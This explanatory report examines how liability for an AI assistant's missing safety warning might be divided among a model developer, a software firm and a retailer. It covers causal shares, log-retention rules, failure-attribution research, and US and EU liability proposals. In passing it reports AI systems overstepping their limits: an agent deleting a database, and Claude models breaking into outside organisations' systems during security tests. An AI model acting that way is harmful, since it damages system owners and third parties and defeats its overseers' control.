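The shares add up to 29 points. With two factors, the method splits the 26 joint points equally and gives the prompt the 3 points it adds on its own. The equal split is a convention of the method and doesn't show that the two factors were equally important.

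Shah applies the same calculation to the steps of an agent's run. If a failure occurs only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to about twice the total. In an artificial case with a known answer, Shah's method gave the two responsible steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step a score of about zero. These results show that the arithmetic works, but Shah tested the method only on artificial cases, so they don't show whether it can settle a real dispute.

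The test grows quickly as factors are added. If the software firm had also fine-tuned the model, there would be eight combinations to test and six orders in which to change the factors. The firm would also have to repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, because Fraser's team found that the seed alone could change how a model behaved.

### The choice of comparison model

The shares depend heavily on which model the investigator chooses for comparison. Suppose every candidate omits the warning 1% of the time with the neutral prompt, but the candidates react differently to the retailer's prompt:

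| Comparable model's omissions with the retailer's prompt | Share of the assistant's model | Share of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.5 points | 14.5 points |
| 4% | 13 points | 16 points |
| 28% | 1 point | 28 points |

The accident is the same in every row. The retailer will want to compare the model with the most careful rival, while the developer will prefer a careless one. Before seeing any results, a fair investigator would choose several models that were similar in price and available when the software firm made its choice, and would then report every comparison.

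Even several rival models may not be independent of one another. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) warns that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. The 28% row could therefore mean that the prompt was unreasonable, or that most developers had neglected the same weakness. The second explanation is more plausible here, since two sentences leave enough room for the warning. In that case, the comparison would clear the developer merely because its competitors were no better.

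The investigator also chooses what to compare the retailer's prompt with. Instead of the neutral prompt, the investigator could use one that keeps the two-sentence limit but adds "Always include essential safety warnings." If omissions fell to 1%, the retailer could have kept its short answers and avoided nearly all of the risk by adding that line.

### Why a causal share is not a legal share

The 13 and 16 points are about 45% and 55% of the increase. The law uses different criteria to divide the customer's compensation, so the shares need not match these percentages.

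Courts often start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The assistant omits the warning in 30 of every 100 answers. Roughly one of those omissions would also have occurred with the neutral prompt, and roughly four with the comparable model. If neither change would have removed a warning that the original answer contained, the chance that the neutral prompt would have prevented a given omission is 29/30, or about 97%. The chance that the comparable model would have prevented it is 26/30, or about 87%. The original prompt and the original model were therefore each far more likely than not to have been necessary for the omission. The two percentages add up to much more than 100%, so they can't be used as shares of the compensation.

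The test also concerns only the missing warning. It can't show whether the customer would have read a warning and unplugged the machine.

The percentages also don't reflect what the companies knew. If the developer had warned the software firm that strict length limits remove safety advice, all four figures in the table would be the same, but the case against the developer would be much weaker. Attributing a failure to the "prompt" also doesn't show which company was responsible, because the retailer typed the limit but may have copied it from a template that the software firm recommended.

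An investigator also has to decide which factors to include in the calculation. The customer's question was one cause of the answer, and including it would give it a share. Nobody would reduce the customer's compensation for asking a garden shop about a wood chipper, so the investigator leaves the question out. That is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about who was entitled to do what, which can't be derived from the calculation.

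The figures would still help a judge divide the cost between the companies, because they show that neither can blame the other for the whole failure.

### When nobody can run the test

An unannounced update can make the test misleading. If the developer retrains its hosted model in May to keep warnings in short answers, the model will omit few warnings with either prompt when the test is replayed in June, and the version that ran in April will seem not to be at fault. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log changes to both the training and the software around the model for each new version. A log would show that the model had changed, but the investigator would still need access to the old version. If the developer has retired that version, outsiders can't run it, even if the developer still has the weights, and testing its successor won't establish how the old version behaved. A firm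 that runs its own copy of a model can avoid this problem by keeping the file.

Logs can disappear even sooner. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policy. The wood chipper conversation broke no rule, so its log would be kept for only 30 days, and someone with an injured hand may not have found a lawyer by then. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Developers have good privacy reasons to delete conversations, since some contain medical or financial details. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default period, extend it when someone needs to investigate, and store logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

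Trade secrets should not be a major obstacle to this test, because the investigator needs to run the right version of the model with the right prompt but doesn't need to see the weights or the training data. A neutral expert could run the test under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the four percentages. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle if the investigator wants to know why the model reacts so badly to a length limit. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose secure access to the model itself, for instance on the developer's premises.

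EU law presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence. It is unclear whether this presumption would apply to a defendant that had deleted the logs as a matter of routine before anyone complained.

### Which logs the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications or help companies monitor the system in use. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) (AI Act Service Desk) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

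Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If a hiring tool runs on a hosted model, some of the most useful records may be on the model developer's servers. These three articles don't require the developer to keep any records, because it is not the provider of the hiring tool.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require logs to record the model version, system prompt or temperature. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A provider could argue that a log of times and outputs is enough, but a substantial modification would be hard to trace without a record of changes to the prompt.

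Even a full technical log may not show whose choice caused a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people and systems divide the work, and that records of inputs, outputs and errors can miss this. A log could show that a recruiter approved a ranking of job applicants without showing whether the recruiter had the time or authority to reject it.

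Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments did not reword Articles 12, 19 or 26. But the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission limit several duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, for AI in products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The wood chipper assistant is probably not high-risk, so for that product the six-month minimum would not apply to anyone.

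### Can software find the faulty step?

Investigators who can't replay a failure may have only a transcript, and an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of steps. Several research teams have tried using language models to find the mistake. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In each, they looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and only 14.2% for identifying the step.

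Newer methods do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on cases from the same collection. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how an error spread. The table gives the best figure from each test, and the two figures in the same row may come from different models.

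| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, shorter runs (9 steps on average) | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, longer runs (29 steps on average) | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, the same 184 failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, failures with a planted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row is the least relevant to a dispute between companies. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of that collection inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Every failure therefore has one known cause. The wood chipper failure had two causes that each did little damage alone, so the 80% figure probably overstates how well the method would handle similar cases.

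Good records help software, as well as people, find the cause of a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete inputs and descriptions of each system. Their best method that only read the records found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases when it had the inputs and descriptions, and in 17% when it didn't. Letting the method re-run parts of the system raised the 30% figure only to 33%.

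Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently from Zhang. If a later component was meant to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component. Suppose the software firm had installed a filter to stop repair answers without warnings, and the filter let this one through. The decisive step would be the model's answer under Zhang's definition, but the filter's miss under Chen's. Two programs using different definitions could therefore both be accurate and still attribute the same failure to different companies.

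Automated methods for finding the step that caused a failure would add little for a simple assistant, even if they were perfectly accurate. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if replacing it and re-running the rest changes the outcome. In the wood chipper case, that step is obviously the assistant's answer. Everyone agrees that the answer was bad, but they disagree about whether the model or the limit caused it. Automated methods are more promising for long runs, such as the one in which Replit's agent deleted a database, because it is hard to find the step that went wrong.

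### Recording the choices before an accident

Replays can show which choice mattered, but an investigator needs records from before the accident to tell whether anyone had a reason to choose differently. McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety work, in which developers test a model's general abilities and safeguards, from "downstream" work, in which engineers study a finished system where people will use it. They want risks to be easier to trace between the two, and consider this traceability fundamental to allocating responsibility.

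McDermid and colleagues build on a method from older safety engineering. Engineers take a prompt word such as "omission", ask where a system could fail to provide something it should, and work out what harm would follow. They suggest that developers' tests could identify general kinds of failure for downstream engineers to examine in their own products.

For the wood chipper assistant, the record might start with the developer's finding that short answers tend to omit warnings. The software firm would note that its product lets retailers limit answer length, and that a customer might therefore open a machine that is still plugged in. It would also record the filter it added to prevent this. The retailer would record when it set the limit and what it tested afterwards. An investigator could then see whether the developer had kept its finding to itself, the software firm had ignored it, or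 the retailer had changed the prompt after the last test.

McDermid and colleagues regard extending these methods to general-purpose models as a research problem, and a garden shop is unlikely to produce a formal safety analysis. But the shop could easily keep a dated copy of each prompt, with the name of the person who changed it and the questions they tested it with.

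## Which division of liability would prevent the most harm?

One way to assign liability is to choose the rule that would prevent future accidents at the lowest cost, regardless of who deserves blame for this one. The garden shop can keep dated copies of its prompts for almost nothing, and it can test the model with fifteen questions about dangerous machines in an afternoon. Retraining the model to keep warnings in short answers would cost the developer far more, but it would also protect all of the developer's other customers.

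The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should mainly reduce the sum of two costs, the harm that accidents do and the expense of avoiding them. A good rule wouldn't push anyone to prevent an accident when prevention would cost more than the harm. The loss should fall on the party that can avoid accidents most cheaply, even if it did nothing wrong, because that party will then compare the two costs and take any precaution worth taking.

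Dividing liability is simplest when only one party can do much about the danger. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell also analysed accidents that two parties can each help prevent. If drivers had to pay for every pedestrian they hit, they would have a good reason to slow down, but pedestrians would have less financial reason to look before crossing. Shavell showed that a rule can give both sides a reason to take care by making what each pays depend on how careful it was. His two parties are the injurer and the victim, but much the same reasoning applies to two companies whose product injures someone else.

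### A cheap test and an expensive fix

Suppose a weakness in a model causes expected harm of 100 in each deployment that has it. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance, so a 1% chance of losing 10,000 counts as 100. A deployer can test its product for 10, which cuts the harm to 20. The developer can fix the model once for 60, which cuts the harm to 50 in every deployment. If both act, the harm falls to 10. The total cost, including precautions and remaining harm, is:

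| | One deployment | Ten deployments | *n* deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 100 | 1,000 | 100*n* |
| Only the deployers test | 30 | 300 | 30*n* |
| Only the developer fixes the model | 110 | 560 | 60 + 50*n* |
| Both | 80 | 260 | 60 + 20*n* |

For one deployment, testing alone is cheapest. Adding the fix would cost 60 and save only 10, by reducing the remaining harm from 20 to 10. But every further deployment with the same weakness saves another 10, and the developer pays for the fix only once. Doing both is cheaper when:

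60 + 20*n* < 30*n*, so *n* > 6

When a failure recurs, more of the responsibility therefore falls on the developer. Deployers remain responsible too, because a test that costs 10 still prevents harm of 40 after the developer has fixed the model.

The threshold depends on how well the deployers test. If their tests cut the harm to 12 instead of 20, the fix would save only 2 per deployment and would be worth making only if more than 30 deployments shared the weakness.

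### What each company would do

These totals show what the companies should do together, but each company looks at its own costs. Suppose ten deployments share the weakness. The companies would respond to different rules as follows:

| Who bears the loss | Do the deployers test? | Does the developer fix the model? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployers | Yes | No | 300 |
| Each side bears half | Yes | No | 300 |
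| The developer | No | Yes | 560 |
| Whoever skipped a worthwhile precaution | Yes | Yes | 260 |

An equal split of liability gives the developer only half the benefit of its own fix. The fix costs 60 and prevents harm of 10 per deployment, of which the developer saves 5. With ten deployments, the developer would spend 60 to save 50, so it doesn't make the fix. It does so only when more than twelve deployments share the weakness. With seven to twelve, the fix would prevent more harm than it costs, but nobody makes it.

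Making the developer bear all the liability is worse in this example. Deployers stop testing because they would pay for the tests and save nothing, and the total rises to 560.

The last row also divides liability, but according to fault. If the deployers test and the developer skips the fix, only the developer is at fault. It would have to pay for the remaining harm of 200, so it spends 60 on the fix. A deployer that skips its test after the developer has fixed the model would have to pay for harm of 50, so it spends 10 on the test. Once everyone has been careful, harm of 10 per deployment remains, and under a pure fault rule the injured people would bear it. The law could make the deployers strictly liable for that harm without giving either side a reason to be less careful.

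A fault rule would be hard for judges to apply because they would have to know what a fix costs and how many deployments need it. A judge who hears about one injury sees only one deployment, and the developer was right not to spend 60 on a fix for one deployment. To show that the developer was at fault, the customer would need evidence from other companies' products, such as incident reports, which often never reach the developer.

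Contracts could in principle correct a bad liability rule, but they would be hard to arrange and enforce. Ten deployers that would each gain 10 from the fix could together pay the developer 60 and still be better off. But the garden shop doesn't know that a pharmacy has the same problem, and each deployer would prefer the others to pay. A developer that bore the whole loss could require its customers to test, but it would struggle to check that they had.

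### Putting the deployer first

The argument for making the deployer pay first is that it controls the context. The garden retailer chose to offer repair advice and can stop at any time. Its test also prevents the most harm for the money in the example, avoiding harm of 80 at a cost of 10. A deployer that pays for accidents has another reason to consider whether it should offer the assistant at all. Shavell stressed this point because a company that takes care but pays nothing for the harm that still occurs may do too much of a risky activity.

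Many deployers can't pay full damages, which weakens this position. Shavell examined the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the garden shop is liable for everything but would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of a typical award. Its expected liability is then 10 without the test and 2 with it. The test costs 10 and saves the shop only 8, so the shop skips it, although it would have prevented expected harm of 80. In this example, any shop that can pay less than an eighth of the damages has no financial reason to test.

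Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged less to shops that had tested the model. Joint and several liability would also help, because a developer that might have to pay a bankrupt shop's share has a reason to ask how the shop is using the model.

Blame can also fall on someone further down the chain than the deployer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators blamed the operators, although the control room's instruments had misled them about a valve that was stuck open.

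A rule that makes the deployer pay can lead it to shift blame onto its staff, even though the rule itself doesn't blame them. An employer that is liable for a hiring tool may find it cheaper to have a recruiter approve every ranking than to test the tool properly. If the recruiter has only an afternoon to review 300 applications, this approval prevents very little harm, but it lets the employer blame the recruiter when the tool fails.

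### Putting the developer first

Developers usually know more about their models than anyone else, have more money than most of their customers, and can fix a weakness everywhere at once. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted template state laws on this basis. Its product liability bill would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also authorise joint and several liability along the supply chain.

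A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make these developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute argues in its summary of the bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) that strict liability gives developers "a powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. The bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a developer. Otherwise, developers could use their standard terms to shift both the cost and the incentive to their customers.

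Some evidence suggests that developers can greatly change how their models behave. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, by the communication scholar Martin Hilbert, cites scores from a child-safety benchmark called KORA. On emotional grooming and manipulation, Grok 4 scored 0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 90%. OpenAI's models went from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then back to 77% for GPT-5.4. Hilbert concludes that the scores reflect commercial choices rather than the limits of the technology. The gaps suggest that better training was possible, but the scores don't measure what that training cost or how the models behave under a deployer's instructions.

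The main worry about this position, which Goldman raised about *Garcia*, is that developers would stop licensing their models. They might also raise their prices or refuse some customers. Suppose a developer that has to pay for every accident has 1,000 customers. Ten have risky uses, each with remaining harm of 10, and the other 990 have harmless ones. If the developer spreads the total of 100 evenly, each customer pays 0.1, so the risky customers pay a hundredth of the harm they do and the rest pay for accidents they can't cause. The developer could charge the risky customers more only if it knew which ones they were.

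Developers also earn only part of what their models are worth to other people, so a developer that paid for all the harm might withdraw a model that did more good than harm. This is a better argument against strict liability for all harm than against liability for weaknesses worth fixing. In the example, a developer that makes the fix pays only 60 under the fault rule, however many customers it has.

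### Shares based on each design choice

Hilbert would divide responsibility according to the human choices that shaped the output. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* sorts these choices into five layers, which would apply to the wood chipper accident roughly like this:

| Layer | What people decide there | In the wood chipper case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training rewards | The developer's definition of a good answer |
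| 1. Training and alignment | The data, the model's design and its refinement | Training that didn't keep the warning in short answers |
| 2. Deployment | The prompt, safeguards, audience and use | The two-sentence limit, the missing filter and the offer of repair advice |
| 3. Use | What the user asks | A plain question about a jammed machine |
| 4. Duty of care | How people monitor and correct the system | The response to earlier complaints |

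At each layer, a court would ask whether the choice was the party's own, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility follows. The more specifically a party intended the output, the more responsible it is. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chose the odds of each result rather than the result itself, and it should answer for what it knew or should have known about the rare, harmful ones. If it clearly warned about them, responsibility could shift to the companies and people downstream.

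This approach is good at finding everyone involved, and it keeps the developer and deployer from blaming only each other. But it lowers the share of a general-purpose model's developer, who has the least specific intention about any particular answer. Because the model is general-purpose, it is also in thousands of products, so the developer's fix could prevent the most harm. This gap between intention and prevention narrows when the developer can foresee the harm. After four reports that short answers lose their warnings, the developer knows about the risk it has created, and both approaches would make it more responsible than before.

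Hilbert accepts joint and several liability where nobody can separate the contributions, and doesn't claim that shares can be precise. Hilbert also suggests pooled funds where shares are hard to prove. The United States has such a fund for people who may have been injured by certain vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come through settlements, without the government finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay someone injured by a bankrupt shop's AI assistant, but it would do little to prevent such injuries if careful and careless companies paid the same levy.

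### Colorado divides liability by fault

Colorado has enacted a rule similar to the one in the last row of the earlier table, but only for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in seven areas, including jobs, housing, loans and health care, but it doesn't cover advice about wood chippers.

From 1 January 2027, the developer of such a system must tell deployers about its intended uses, its known limitations and the circumstances in which they shouldn't use it. The developer must also notify them of updates likely to affect the results. These disclosures are more useful than the EU's minimum list for general-purpose models, which leaves out failure modes. The deployer must tell people that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of a decision against someone, the deployer must explain the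 technology's role and how to find out more, including the system's name, version and developer where it has that information.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the Act creates no new right to sue. But if an applicant sues under existing discrimination law, the court must divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. For example, an employer in Denver would be solely liable if it ranked applicants with software sold for writing marketing copy.

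The Act also voids contracts that would make one company cover the other's share of liability for discrimination. A vendor that sells a hiring tool therefore can't use an indemnity to shift its share to a small employer. It can still do so for a use it never intended, if it has met its documentation duties.

The Act is less effective at holding the company at the top of the supply chain liable. A firm that makes a component counts as a developer only if, among other things, it intended the component for this kind of system. Even then, it doesn't count if another company builds the component into such a system without the firm's "actual knowledge". The developer of a general-purpose model could therefore stay outside the Act by not asking what its customers build. If a hundred hiring tools inherited the same weakness from that model, the Act might not cover the company that could fix it at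 the lowest cost.

The Act also doesn't create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. Suppose an applicant wins $50,000, and the court assigns 60% of the fault to a vendor that has gone bankrupt and the rest to the employer. Unless another rule makes the employer pay the whole sum, the applicant gets only the employer's share, $20,000.

The rules on human review partly address Elish's warning. A rejected applicant can ask for a review by someone with the training, information and authority to change the decision. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output, so a recruiter who only clicks "approve" wouldn't qualify. But employers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and those with the most applications can most easily argue that reviews are not.

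Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026. It replaces a 2024 law that gave both developers and deployers of high-risk systems a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Baker Botts. The AI developer x.AI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on its side, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new rules start in January unless the lawsuit delays them.

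### The AI LEAD Act starts with the developer

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, or a broken promise about the product, or under strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary describes the bill as a way to encourage companies to develop safe systems without prescribing how.

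All of these claims are against the developer. A deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, or if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In the latter case, the deployer can be liable in the developer's place and can then try to recover the money. If none of these conditions applies, the court must dismiss the deployer once a solvent developer is part of the case.

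The wood chipper accident shows a problem with this division. The two-sentence limit would count as a substantial modification only if the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and if it altered the system's purpose, function, design or use. A limit chosen from a menu would not meet the first condition. The retailer would then owe nothing under the bill, even if its managers had skipped every test and ignored a month of complaints, because neither is a modification or an intentional misuse. In the numerical example, deployers stop testing under this rule. State law would fill some of the gap, since the bill overrides it only where the two conflict and lets states keep stronger protections.

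The bill also leaves unclear who the developer is. Its definition includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. That covers the software firm, which designed the assistant, and very probably the company that trained the model. The bill has rules for dividing responsibility between developers and deployers but none for two developers, who are the usual parties to a dispute when one company builds on another's model.

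The bill is clearer than the EU's Product Liability Directive about harm caused by both a weakness in the model and a deployer's change. The developer is still liable, because it escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by someone else's substantial modification. The claimant could sue both companies, but the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The phrase is odd because joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss. If courts read it as limiting each company to its own portion, an injured person would lose a bankrupt deployer's share.

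The bill is also poorly suited to recurring failures. A claimant who alleges a defective design must prove that a better one was available when the developer sold or distributed the product. Liability for a missing warning depends on what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product left its control. Developers often learn only from later reports that many deployments share a weakness. A claimant could argue that a hosted model never leaves the developer's control, but the bill doesn't address the point.

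The latest action wtfvote.us lists for the *AI LEAD Act* is its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day the senators introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

### The SAFE AI Act is still a draft

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in a press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that it was a discussion draft by 4 December and describe it as the strongest of three current proposals on frontier AI. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against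 third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the liability rule also puts the developer first, but for a narrower kind of harm. It fits the security tests in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The owners of those systems had no contract with anyone involved and could have done little to prevent a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The rule fits much less well when a shop's AI assistant leaves out a warning. The customer was using the assistant, so may not count as a third party, and a court might not regard an incomplete answer as an action.

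Even for break-ins, making only the developer pay could give a testing firm less reason to check its own connections. Either firm could have found that mistake, and the check would have cost far less than retraining a model. A developer could require the check in its contracts, but many deployers are shops and offices that no developer will inspect.

Other members of Congress have proposed different divisions. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan group of senators wants both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Holding both liable is closer to the division that the numerical example supports, provided that each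 company's liability depends on the precautions it skipped rather than on a fixed share.
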